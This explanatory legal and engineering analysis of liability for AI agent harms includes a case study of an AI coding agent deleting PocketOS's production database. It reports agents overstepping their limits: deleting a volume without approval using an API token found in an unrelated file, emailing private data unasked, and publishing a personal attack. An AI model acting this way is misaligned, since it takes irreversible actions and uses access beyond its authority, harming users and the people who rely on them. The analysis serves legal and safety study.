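The classification could help an investigator decide where to look first. If the patients' families complain that nobody would overrule the algorithm, the investigator can check how often reviewers overruled it. But people can misjudge how much control they had. Killoran and Park also link each kind of reaction to legal duties, such as a deployer's duty of care. These links can help generate questions, but a strong public reaction cannot show that anyone breached a duty or that the breach caused the harm.

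### Is law or engineering more likely to blame the nearest person?

Engineers' findings about cause are open to criticism too. Rasmussen observed that accident investigators typically conclude that the "root cause" was an error by someone directly involved, such as a pilot, a process operator or a train driver. Many safety researchers now treat human error as a symptom of problems elsewhere in the system. The NTSB largely takes that approach in its long analysis of the Uber crash, but in the sentence that most newspapers would quote, it names human error as the cause.

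Criminal law is probably the most likely to single out an individual, because prosecutors have to prove that a particular defendant committed an offence, and a person who broke a clear rule is easier to prosecute than a company whose managers each made a small, defensible decision. In the Tempe case, only Vasquez was convicted of a crime.

Tort law is less prone to blaming the person nearest the accident when that person is an employee, because the employer usually pays and has more money. This protection doesn't apply when the person is a customer. In *Benavides*, the Autopilot case, Tesla did not have to pay the driver's share of the compensation.

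The shop's manager is in a similar position to that driver. Adding an approval step to the software company's agent may prevent some false payments, but it also gives the company someone to blame for the rest. Under several-only liability, the company saves money with every percentage point of fault that a jury shifts to the user. Before giving much weight to a click on "approve", a court should therefore ask whether the manager had the time and information to make a real decision.

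### Where the approaches agree

In many American states, a plaintiff who claims that a product's design is defective must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. An engineer looking for a remedy asks almost the same question. Neither has to decide first whether a human or a machine was "the" cause.

Uber adopted a safer alternative design after the crash. It changed the frequency of its radars so that they would not interfere with the Volvo's, and left the Volvo's emergency braking on during tests. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, had recreated the crash with a standard Volvo of the same model and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The NTSB concluded that leaving the braking on made testing safer, and an expert for Herzberg's family could have used the same design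 to argue that Uber had been careless. Uber was not selling the test car, so the claim would probably have been for negligence, but a court can consider a safer alternative in negligence cases too.

A court and an engineer would still need different amounts of evidence. To recover damages for Herzberg's death, her family would have had to show that a safety change would more likely than not have saved her. An engineer could recommend the same change even if it would have given her only a one-in-three chance of surviving, because it would also help other pedestrians.

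Engineers can also act on faults that had nothing to do with the accident. Uber had no programme for managing fatigue and had never given Vasquez a drug test, despite its own policy. The NTSB found no evidence that fatigue or drugs had affected her, but it criticised both omissions as signs of a poor safety culture. In a lawsuit over Herzberg's death, neither omission would pass the but-for test.

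## Does an AI agent's own decision break the legal chain?

After the Uber crash, investigators could ask what the person at the wheel should have done, but when an AI agent takes the harmful step, there may be no such person. The furniture shop's manager asked for a tidy customer list and never mentioned email. The software company that sold the agent and the developer that trained its model knew that agents make mistakes, but neither expected this one to send a woman's secret address to her former husband. The woman cannot sue the agent, because it is not a legal person and owns nothing.

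Negligence requires carelessness, not intent. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* therefore overstates the rule when it says that tort law traditionally requires a clear causal link between human intent and the harm. That requirement would make the woman's case hopeless. The agent's decision matters because a defendant may argue that it put her injury outside the scope of liability.

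### Is the agent's act a superseding cause?

The software company could argue that its role ended when it sold the agent. The agent later took a step that nobody had ordered or expected, and the company could call that choice a superseding cause, as another person's deliberate act can sometimes be.

Some legal scholars come close to accepting that an AI agent's own decision breaks the legal chain. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) cites Mark Chinen, who argues that a system's autonomous development cuts the link between any human decision and the harm. Yaniv Benhamou and Justine Ferland also argue that an AI's unforeseeable actions often break the causal chain, even when somebody handled the system carelessly.

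The argument that an agent's own decision breaks the legal chain is weak whenever the risk of that decision is what called for care, because the Third Restatement's risk test keeps the earlier party liable for that danger. For example, selling an office agent with mail access and no approval step is careless mainly because the agent might send something it shouldn't. If it does, the seller cannot avoid liability by blaming the agent's decision.

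The agent's act is also hardly independent of the people the argument would protect from liability. The developer's training shaped how the agent tends to behave, the software company gave it tools, and the shop gave it the task and the customer list. The agent's inability to pay damages is a less convincing reason to reject the argument, because a freak storm cannot pay damages either and can still end someone's liability.

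The argument has more force when the agent does something unrelated to the original carelessness. Suppose the company's only mistake was to give the agent mail access it did not need. The agent uses the mailbox to open an account with an online broker, then loses the shop's money on shares. It could not have opened the account without the mailbox, which satisfies the but-for test. But trading losses are not an obvious reason to keep an agent away from email, and a court might reasonably refuse to make the company pay for them just because it gave the agent that access. The shop would do better to argue that the company should have limited the agent's payments.

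### What did anyone have to foresee?

A defendant that cannot call the agent's act a superseding cause can still say that nobody could have foreseen it. Whether that is true depends on how the court describes what happened. At least three descriptions fit the shop's email:

- An agent exceeded its task.
- An agent with mail access sent private information to the wrong person.
- An agent merged two customer records because they shared a surname and an old address, then emailed both people to ask for confirmation.

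Anyone selling an agent could foresee the first, but almost nobody could foresee the third. Abungu expects plaintiffs to describe the risk in general terms and defendants to focus on the particular chain of events.

Under the third description, a plaintiff would have to prove too much, because a company can know roughly how often its agent will fail without knowing how. Suppose there are 10,000 different ways for an agent to email the wrong person, and each has a one-in-100-million chance of happening with any given email. No engineer would predict a particular one, but together they would misdirect about one email in 10,000. A company whose agents send a million emails a week should therefore expect about 100 such mistakes every week.

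The first description is too broad because it makes almost every harm foreseeable, so the test no longer limits liability. The second fits this case best because it matches the risk that the missing precaution addresses. An approval step guards against misdirected email, whatever the agent's reason for sending it.

American courts already describe risks in fairly general terms when they decide whether someone was careless. Abungu borrows an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they were equally careless because they exposed other people to the same dangers. At the proximate-cause stage, courts ask whether the injury was of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk. A claim can still fail if an unexpected chain of events led to the injury, and defendants have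 many ways to argue this when an AI agent is involved.

Courts also judge defendants by what they knew or should have known at the time. The first person hurt by a new kind of agent behaviour will therefore have a weaker claim than someone hurt after the behaviour has become known.

### Abungu's remedy

Abungu would settle part of this dispute before it reaches a jury. Judges decide whether a defendant owed a duty of care, and in states such as New York they look closely at the facts of the case. In Abungu's example, a hospital's scheduling agent wrongly gives a heart patient a low priority for surgery, and the patient dies. The developer says the error came from an unforeseeable interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data. Under New York's approach, a judge could accept that argument, find that the developer owed no duty, and end the case.

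Abungu proposes that judges in those states treat personal injury as a foreseeable category of harm when it results from the misuse, malfunction or misalignment of an autonomous agent that the defendant developed. (Misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what people intended.) In states such as Iowa, where courts already presume a duty, only an extraordinary reason, such as a serious national security concern, could displace that duty. The patient's family would still have to persuade a jury that the developer was careless and that the death was a foreseeable result.

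The justification is that developers chose unpredictability. They could have used more transparent methods, such as decision trees, but preferred large neural networks because these perform better. Abungu calls such decisions "abstraction choices" and thinks it unfair for developers to escape liability by pointing to unpredictability they built in.

This argument is persuasive for the hospital, which could schedule surgery with software that follows explicit rules, but less so for the shop. No decision tree can act on an instruction like "tidy up the customer list", so the seller's choice was whether to sell such an agent at all. A court could still hold the seller liable for selling it, but that reasoning is closer to strict liability than to negligence.

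A bigger difficulty is that Abungu leaves proximate cause unchanged, reasoning that juries already give both sides a fair chance at that stage. A developer that fails to convince the judge that an interaction was unforeseeable can make the same argument to the jury. Gabriel Weil, whom Abungu cites, wants courts to describe the risk in general terms when deciding proximate cause, which would address the problem more directly. Abungu's rule is also limited to personal injury, so it would help the woman if her former husband hurt her, but would not help the shop recover the $4,800 it paid on a false invoice.

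### Who should bear the loss?

A court that finds the harm foreseeable still has to choose among the parties. Yao accepts that a general description of the risk can help establish a duty of care, but points out that it does not show how to divide the fault. Yao's solution is to look at how the human and the agent shared the planning, then borrow rules that courts already apply to people who work together. There are three categories:

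- *Pure tool use*: the user controls each step, as with a calculator. Ordinary product liability applies if the tool is defective.
- *Joint planning*: the user sets a goal and the agent chooses the means, or the agent gives advice and the user acts on it.
- *Drift*: the agent replaces the user's goal with one that the user never saw or accepted.

Yao would have courts classify a harmful step by checking the agent's log. They would ask whether a person set an overall goal, whether a chain of steps connects that goal to the harmful step, whether the step was within the agent's permissions, and whether it crossed a high-risk boundary without confirmation. The shop's email counts as joint planning because the answer to all four questions is yes. The manager set the goal, and the agent wrote the email to confirm a merger that was part of tidying the list. The agent had mail access, and it contacted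 outsiders without asking.

Yao compares this kind of joint planning to hiring an independent contractor. Someone who specifies only the result is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. The loss would therefore fall mainly on the software company or the model developer, because it let the agent take such a step unsupervised. The shop would bear some of the loss if it had knowingly given the agent broad discretion.

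The result can be different when a person acts on an agent's advice. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Yao would hold the developer at least partly responsible if its interface presented such citations as real, but would place most of the responsibility on the lawyers if the interface had told them to check the citations. The Meta employee who followed an agent's wrong answer and exposed company data was in a similar position to the lawyers.

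One incident can also move between categories. In February 2026, a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack after its proposed code was rejected. Its operator had told it to find bugs, respond to other programmers and write a blog, which counts as joint planning. Yao thinks the agent moved towards drift when it turned a dispute about code into an attack on a person.

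For drift, Yao borrows the rule that an employer is not liable when an employee abandons the job for a "frolic" of their own. The comparison is less exact than Yao suggests, because the employee has to pay for harm done on a frolic and an agent can't. Yao therefore transfers the loss to the developer under strict product liability, and that rule alone makes the developer liable. The contractor comparison, oddly, may make a manager who types five vague words less likely to pay than one who carefully specifies each step, because the first manager controls less of the agent's method. A court could treat the vague instruction as careless, but then it would be applying the ordinary standard of reasonable care.

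Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, asks instead which rule would give each party a good reason to prevent harm. The answer depends largely on whether the person harmed chose to rely on the agent. A client who replaces a lawyer with an AI tool chose to rely on it, but a cyclist hit by a semi-autonomous car did not. Herbosch calls anyone who chooses to use an agent a "deployer", so the term covers a shop that uses one as well as a software company.

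In Herbosch's ideal system, the developer would be strictly liable for most harm, which would encourage it to improve the agent and explain the agent's limits. The more freely a deployer chose to rely on the agent, and the better informed it was, the more of the loss it would bear. Lawfare gives the example of someone who uses ChatGPT in place of a lawyer despite explicit warnings. People who never chose to rely on the agent, such as the woman in the shop's case, could claim from both the developer and the deployer.

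Herbosch also doubts that a deployer's carelessness will often free the developer from liability. Excusing developers on that ground would reward them for designing agents that draw attention to deployers' mistakes instead of preventing harm.

Tying liability to knowledge gives a business a reason not to read the warnings. Courts could instead ask what a sensible business would have learned, but a developer might then shift its losses to customers by giving them a long enough list of risks. Herbosch accepts that developers cannot fully warn about behaviour they cannot fully predict, and would expect less of people who use complex systems such as autonomous cars. Many general-purpose agents are at least as hard for their users to understand, so the principle would probably shift less of the loss to users than it first appears to.

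Any rule based on fault must also account for the mistakes that even carefully made agents make. Suppose a well-trained agent would misdirect two emails in every 10,000, and a carelessly trained one misdirects three. The carelessness accounts for only one error in three. If nothing else distinguishes the errors, no victim can prove that the carelessness more likely than not caused their injury, and the developer pays nobody. Herbosch suggests extending "loss of chance", a doctrine that courts use mainly in medical cases, so that victims can recover for an increased risk of harm. Each victim might then receive a third of their loss. Another option is to make the developer disprove causation.

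Showing that the developer was careless can be just as hard, because much of the relevant expertise is inside AI companies. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes keeping negligence as the main rule and adding a "malfunction doctrine". A plaintiff who proved that a model had behaved in a clearly flawed way could take the case to a jury without other evidence of carelessness. The jury could find for the plaintiff but would not have to. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had been careful.

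Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability partly because negligence can take account of a model's benefits to people other than its developer and customers. Negligence also covers harms that involve no sale, such as those from a stolen model or from an agent that a developer uses internally. But because negligence law rarely compensates purely financial loss, a consumer cheated by a carelessly made sales agent might recover nothing. Ramakrishnan wants courts to recognise a duty to take care not to release agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them.

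The malfunction doctrine resembles an old rule, *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a jury infer carelessness from an accident that does not ordinarily happen without it. That inference is reasonable when a model encourages a child to commit suicide, but less so for the shop's false invoice. A clerk who misread an invoice would have committed no crime, and even a careful developer's model will sometimes misread one. The doctrine would therefore help more with shocking behaviour than with ordinary mistakes, which are probably much more common.

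Ramakrishnan also acknowledges that liability can discourage developers from investigating the risks of their own models, and that it cannot properly deter harms large enough to bankrupt them. Ramakrishnan therefore calls for regulation as well.

Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that an agent's conduct can have legal consequences without the law treating the agent as a person. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* that courts already infer intent from conduct and attribute intentions to companies, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay would similarly attribute an agent's conduct to the people and organisations behind it.

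They propose five factors for deciding when to treat that conduct as intentional: how far the agent went beyond its instructions, how persistently it pursued a goal, whether its design encouraged people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and where it was operating. The shop's agent scores fairly high on the first factor, since nobody asked it to email anyone, but nothing suggests that it persisted past any obstacle.

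This is a convincing reply to anyone who thinks an autonomous agent must be either a legal person or nobody's responsibility. It is less useful for dividing a loss, because the factors help a court decide whether an act was intentional but not whose intention it was. A court that called the agent's act intentional without attributing it to anyone would strengthen the superseding-cause argument, since deliberate acts are the most likely to break the chain.

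| Proposal | Model developer | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abungu | Owes a duty in personal injury cases; pays if a jury finds carelessness and proximate cause | Ordinary negligence rules | Ordinary negligence rules |
| Yao | Pays for drift; may pay for risky steps in joint planning | May pay for risky steps that its product allowed without confirmation | Pays a share if it approved the step or ignored clear warnings |
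| Herbosch | Strictly liable in most cases | Pays more the better informed its choice was | Pays more the better informed its choice was |
| Ramakrishnan | Pays if careless; a clear malfunction is enough to reach a jury | Pays if careless, perhaps under a narrower duty | Ordinary negligence rules |
| Gervais and Nay | Possible, with no fixed share | Possible, with no fixed share | Possible, with no fixed share |

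Under the negligence-based proposals, the injured person bears the loss if everyone was careful. Herbosch's proposal comes closest to avoiding that result, and would use insurance or public subsidies to spread some of the cost when an agent also benefits society.

### The law in force

Since January 2026, California Civil Code section 1714.46, added by AB 316, has barred the defence that the AI acted autonomously. As Lee and colleagues explain, defendants can still dispute causation, foreseeability and comparative fault, and the statute does not create strict liability.

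The software company therefore could not defend itself before a Californian jury by arguing only that the agent made its own decision. It could still argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen this particular email, and it would win if the jury accepted such a narrow description of the risk. The statute will change few results unless courts also insist on describing the risk more generally.

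*Garcia v. Character Technologies* shows how an American court can handle such a case without a theory of machine intention. The case arose from the death of a 14-year-old who had used a Character.AI chatbot. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida allowed several claims to proceed, based on allegations about the product's design, the foreseeability of the harm and each defendant's role. The court did not need to decide whether the chatbot was conscious or a legal person. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury had considered the allegations.

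A Canadian tribunal dealt with the argument more directly in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's website chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation.

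*Moffatt* does not bind American courts. A chatbot that misstates its owner's policy is also an easier case than an agent that chooses its own steps, because the company knows its policy and can check the chatbot's answers against it. The reasoning is still useful for claims against deployers. Ramakrishnan doubts that contract or agency law would make a business pay when its customer-service model malfunctions and makes an unauthorised offer. *Moffatt* suggests that negligence law can sometimes make the business liable, at least when the customer relied on what the system said.

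The European Union's new product liability directive, which covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, goes further by making manufacturers strictly liable. Its recitals, which explain the rules' purpose, address the agent's decision almost directly. They state that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. If somebody else's act also contributed, the manufacturer still owes the injured person full compensation, although the injured person's own fault can reduce it.

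The directive also makes defects and causation easier to prove. A court must presume that a product was defective in any of three situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when the court requires it.
- The product breached mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage.
- The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use.

If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court must presume that the defect caused the damage. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that the defect or the causal link is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

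Foreseeability still matters, but in a narrower form. Unless national law provides otherwise, a manufacturer can usually escape liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This is much harder than showing that the manufacturer itself did not expect the defect, because it depends on what anyone could have known. A developer would struggle to use this argument for an agent's tendency to send unrequested emails, which ordinary testing could reveal.

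The directive compensates only natural persons and does not cover data used for professional purposes, so it would not have helped the shop if the agent had deleted the customer list instead of tidying it. The shop would have had to rely on its contract with the software company or on national law.

In the United States, the AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would let people sue AI developers under rules based on product liability, according to Ramakrishnan. The AI AGENT Act would instead regulate how agents operate. According to The Regulatory Review, covered agents would need documented authorisation from the user, limited in scope and revocable, and would have to keep records of their actions. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in January 2027.

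The first bill would more directly affect who pays, but the second might let courts decide more cases. A court with a record of what the shop had authorised could at least tell whether the agent's email exceeded its permission or the permission was too broad.

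## Who caused the PocketOS database deletion?

PocketOS sells software that car-rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers depended on, in nine seconds. The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental businesses had no record of who they were.

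Four companies were involved in the deletion. PocketOS was the user. Anysphere was the deployer, because the agent was its coding product, Cursor. Cursor was running on Claude Opus 4.6, so Anthropic was the model developer. Railway, the cloud host that stored the data, was the infrastructure provider. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page instead labels PocketOS as the deployer and both Anysphere and Anthropic as developers. Under those labels, a law that made deployers pay would apply to PocketOS instead of Anysphere.

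### Two accounts of the deletion

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* on X the day after the deletion. The agent was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which Railway stores a database. It needed an API token, a digital key that lets a program send Railway commands, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it also worked for deleting volumes. The agent sent one command, and Railway carried it out without asking for confirmation.

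The volume contained the production data and, according to Crane, its backups. The newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. Crane spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway recovered the data that weekend. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that the recovery took 30 minutes once Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, were in touch.

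Railway engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave the company's account in a blog post, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The post confirms the main sequence of events but differs from Crane's account on access tokens and backups.

Crane wrote that every Railway token could do anything, and that customers had asked for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replied that customers could confine a token to a single workspace, project or environment, but he conceded that Railway's sign-up flow for tokens did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest route gave a token too much access. Crane had also complained that nobody could restrict a token to particular operations, such as changing domains, and Railway lists no ordinary token that can be restricted this way. Even with a token confined to PocketOS's production environment, the agent might have deleted the database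 just as easily.

Abdelwahab explains that the command made the backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard, and that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site. The recovery of the data supports this account. But Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still had not told Crane whether it could recover the data. During that time, the rental businesses could not use the surviving copy.

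Each party also stopped tracing causes at a different point. Crane blamed Cursor, Railway and the design of the backups, but left out PocketOS's decision to keep the token in a file. Cooper told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" had received a token with full permissions, although nobody gave it the token. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that many people on X thought PocketOS was equally to blame.

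### Which conditions made a difference?

No court has ruled on the deletion, though Crane wrote that PocketOS had contacted lawyers. The legal conclusions here are based on the public accounts, and the analysis begins with the but-for test.

| Condition | If it had been different | Factual cause? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. | It asks first, and PocketOS says no. | Yes |
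| PocketOS kept the token where the agent could read it. | The agent has no key to Railway. | Very probably, unless it would have found another |
| The token had wide powers. | A token for domains alone stops the deletion. A token for the whole production environment might not. | It depends on the alternative |
| Railway's API deleted volumes immediately. | PocketOS cancels the deletion. | Yes, for almost all the harm |
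| Railway took two days to restore the data. | The database is back on Friday evening. | Yes, for most of the harm to the rental businesses |

The row on immediate deletion relies on how quickly PocketOS noticed. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, so if PocketOS could have undone the deletion, the interruption would probably have been short.

The slow recovery matters as well as the nine-second deletion, because the rental businesses were in trouble mainly on Saturday and Railway turned out to be able to restore the data in half an hour. The reason for the delay is unclear. Crane reported that Cooper had replied on X that such a deletion should not be possible, but complained in the same post that Cooper had not responded publicly. Crane later said that Cooper had stepped in as soon as he found out.

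### Which causes could carry liability?

Under the Third Restatement's risk test, each company is liable only for harm from the risks that made its conduct careless. Railway's conduct fits this test most clearly, because immediate deletion is dangerous when somebody deletes the wrong thing, and that is what happened. Railway's dashboard already gave customers 48 hours to undo the same action, so the company knew about the danger and had a safeguard against it.

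Railway could argue that the agent's decision was a superseding cause. California's AB 316 might not prevent this, because Railway apparently did not develop, modify or use the AI. The argument would probably fail anyway, because a delay before deletion protects against mistakes whether a person or a program makes them.

The main risk of letting Cursor's agent run commands without approval is that it will run a destructive one. According to Crane, Cursor advertised guardrails that could stop commands from destroying production environments. Crane also says that in December 2025 a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in another safeguard, after an agent had deleted files despite instructions to stop. The advertising and the acknowledgment would both help PocketOS show that Cursor could have foreseen the deletion.

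Anthropic would also struggle to call the deletion unforeseeable. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, released in February, acknowledged that the model sometimes took risky actions in coding without asking the user. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes the company's finding of "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" during internal use, which describes well what the agent did at PocketOS two months later.

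But foreseeing a risk doesn't make a developer careless, and Anthropic could use the same documents to show that it had tested the model and disclosed the problem. PocketOS would have to show that a careful developer would have done more. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on a later Anthropic system card, gives that argument some support. In coding tests with prefilled text, Opus 4.6 behaved destructively 40 to 48 per cent of the time, compared with 18 to 25 per cent for Anthropic's later Mythos Preview. This suggests that developers can reduce the tendency, but it doesn't establish that Anthropic could have done so by February. The rates in ordinary use may also be very different.

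PocketOS's own share is harder to judge. If it reasonably believed that the token could only change domains, the foreseeable risk of leaving it in a file was tampering with the company's web addresses, not the deletion of a database. The deletion falls within the risk if a reasonable company would have checked what the token could do. Railway's admission that its token settings were unclear helps PocketOS here. PocketOS has a weaker answer on backups, because losing the original is the obvious danger of having no recent copy elsewhere.

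### The rental businesses and the economic loss rule

Under the economic loss rule, a person generally cannot recover financial losses, even foreseeable ones, in a negligence claim unless the losses result from injury to that person or damage to their property. One reason is that businesses with a contract can decide in advance who will bear such losses. Another is that a single mistake can cause financial losses for an almost unlimited number of strangers.

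California's highest court applied the rule in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), refusing to let local businesses recover income they lost after a huge gas leak drove residents out of the neighbourhood. It had allowed an exception in *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), where a restaurant lost business because a contractor was late finishing work on its premises. The restaurant had no contract with the contractor, but the contractor knew that a delay would hurt that particular restaurant.

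The rental businesses' best claim is against PocketOS for breach of contract, because they paid it for a service that stopped working. The result would depend on what PocketOS had promised about availability and backups, and on any limits on liability in its terms. Most technology contracts exclude key categories of loss, according to Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026). The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The new liability surface of AI agents* explains that the law attributes an agent's actions to its owner, so blaming the agent would not help PocketOS.

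The rental businesses had no contract with Railway, Cursor or Anthropic, so the economic loss rule would probably defeat negligence claims against those companies. The businesses could cite *J'Aire*, but Railway stores data for many customers and had no particular reason to consider Saturday's car rentals. They are more like the shops near the gas leak. If the database had held medication records and a patient had received the wrong drug, the rule would not have blocked the patient's claim.

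PocketOS might try to avoid the rule by arguing that its data were property. American courts have disagreed about whether lost data count as damaged property. The argument is also weaker because PocketOS got its data back, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Its permanent losses were mostly working time and perhaps some customers' trust.

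### What PocketOS agreed to

PocketOS's claims against its suppliers would therefore depend heavily on its contracts with them. The main published terms are Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement*, Cursor's *Terms of Service* and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*.

| | Railway (enterprise customers) | Cursor | Anthropic (direct business customers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most it will pay | The last 12 months' fees | The last six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | The last 12 months' fees |
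| Lost data | Railway excludes liability for it. | The user accepts the risk when code runs automatically. | Anthropic excludes liability for it. |
| Customer's job | Keep its own backups | Evaluate the agent's suggestions and provide safeguards | Decide where a person should review outputs |
| Where disputes go | Courts in San Francisco, without a jury | Courts in two Texas counties | Arbitration |

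PocketOS may not have had an enterprise plan. Railway's *Terms of Service* for other customers also cap damages, but send disputes to arbitration. The Cursor terms in the table date from September 2026, after the incident. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, the version that took effect in January 2026 also made users solely responsible for acting on the agent's code. Schneider (2025), in *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts*, found that Cursor had already put the risk of using such suggestions on users in June 2025.

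Railway's agreement excludes liability even for delay in recovering data, which would cover the slow restoration. The agreement's liability limits do not apply to gross negligence, which is an extreme departure from ordinary care. PocketOS could argue that Railway protected the dashboard, knew why that protection mattered, and left the API without the same protection. Railway would answer that it kept off-site backups and used them to restore everything. Railway probably has the better argument, because keeping working backups shows some care.

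Cursor's clause on automatic execution makes the user "solely responsible" for the effects of a feature that runs code without review. Crane does not say whether PocketOS had turned that feature on. If the feature was off, the clause is irrelevant, and PocketOS could ask why the command ran at all. If it was on, PocketOS could still argue that Cursor had promised guardrails for this situation. Cursor would reply that its terms provide the service "as is" and replace any earlier promises.

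Anthropic's terms probably don't cover PocketOS, which seems to have obtained Claude through Cursor. Without a contract, Anthropic could not rely on its liability cap against PocketOS and would rely on the economic loss rule instead.

Under these terms, PocketOS might have to compensate the rental businesses without a clear way to recover the money from its suppliers. Clifford Chance warns that suppliers' standard indemnities, which are promises to cover a customer's losses from claims by others, do not usually extend to an AI agent's actions.

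### What a cap does to a percentage

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose PocketOS had paid Railway $500 a month and Cursor $200 a month, and lost $200,000 from the deletion. Suppose also that one court could hear every claim. The court ignores the economic loss rule, divides the fault as shown below, and makes each company pay only its own share.

| Party | Share of fault | Share of the loss | Payment after any cap |
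|---|---|---|---|
| Railway | 40% | $80,000 | $6,000 |
| PocketOS | 30% | $60,000 | None (it bears its own share) |
| Cursor | 20% | $40,000 | $1,200 |
| Anthropic | 10% | $20,000 | $20,000 |

The caps reduce the amount PocketOS would collect from $140,000 to $27,200, most of it from Anthropic, the company with the smallest share of fault. If the court also applies the economic loss rule to the claim against Anthropic, PocketOS collects $7,200, or 3.6 per cent of its loss.

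The caps also make the exact percentages of fault almost irrelevant. Railway would pay $6,000 whether the court assigned it 3 per cent of the fault or 95 per cent. Only a finding of gross negligence would raise the payment much, because it would remove Railway's cap and restore the full $80,000. The court could also apply Railway's separate exclusion for lost data, which could reduce the payment to nothing.

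The contracts might send the claims against Railway and Cursor to different forums, so no single court would divide the fault among everyone. A court in Texas and an arbitrator in a Railway case could reach conflicting conclusions about the same nine-second deletion.

### The same incident under CAST

A CAST analyst would begin with two losses. The rental businesses lost access to their bookings, and PocketOS lost its live data and days of work. The hazard was that a program could delete production data without a person's approval and without leaving PocketOS a quick way to restore it. Three safety constraints should have prevented this:

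- No program may delete production data until an authorised person confirms that particular deletion.
- The owner must be able to reverse a deletion for long enough to notice it.
- A recent copy must survive, and the owner must know how to get it back quickly.

In the control structure, Anthropic influences the agent through training. Cursor controls it through standing instructions and approval settings, while PocketOS controls it through tasks, project rules and the credentials it can reach. The agent sends commands to Railway, which controls the volumes and their backups. Railway should tell PocketOS what has happened to its data, and Cursor and Anthropic should learn from their customers how the agent behaves.

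| Controller | Unsafe action | Flaw in its process model | Missing feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Deleted a volume without asking | It took the deletion to affect only staging. | Which environments used the volume |
| PocketOS | Left a powerful token within the agent's reach | It thought the token was for domains and expected the agent to follow its rules. | What the token could do |
| Cursor | Let the command run without approval | It may have expected its instructions or guardrails to stop such commands. | Unknown |
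| Anthropic | Released a model that sometimes took risks without asking | It judged the problem too minor to affect the release. | Perhaps how well deployers' safeguards worked |
| Railway | Deleted the volume at once and was slow to restore it | It assumed that anyone with a valid token meant what they asked for. | Whether a person had approved the deletion |

The entry for the agent comes from its own later explanation, which is doubtful evidence of why it acted. *Agentic AI contracts*, by the Australian law firm Lander & Rogers, goes further and says the agent determined that deletion was the most efficient route to its goal. Crane's account does not show that the agent compared alternatives.

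Railway's mistake was to protect its dashboard against users clicking on the wrong thing without protecting its API in the same way. Abdelwahab explains that developers' scripts relied on the API to carry out commands immediately. The difference was reasonable when almost every program using the API did what an engineer had written. But an AI agent using the API can misunderstand its task, as a person can, so it needed the protection that Railway had given only to people.

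PocketOS and Cursor both relied on written instructions. PocketOS had set safety rules for the project, and Cursor had instructed the agent not to run destructive commands unless the user asked. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that an instruction is not a control boundary if the system can still carry out the forbidden action. This is right, and it applies to people too. Banks lock their vaults because a notice forbidding entry would not physically prevent it.

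In *The AI Didn't Go Rogue. Guardrails Were Never There*, the lawyer Priebe (2026) concludes that the problem was governance and controls, not the danger of agentic AI. That goes too far. Better controls would have stopped this agent, but Anthropic already knew that the model took risks without asking, and a model that asked would have protected even customers whose hosts had no controls. Some guardrails did exist, but Railway had put them on the dashboard, which the agent never used.

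The analysis is least detailed for Cursor and Anthropic. When Tom's Hardware reported the recovery, it had seen no statement from either company about its contribution to the deletion. Crane and Railway described their decisions in detail, so the table may overstate the contributions of those two.

### The two results by party

| Party | Legal analysis | CAST recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Rental businesses | They have a contract claim against PocketOS and probably none against the others. | Save a copy of the next day's bookings each evening. |
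| PocketOS | It may owe its customers money and will probably bear most of its own loss. | Keep production credentials away from agents, and test a backup held with another company. |
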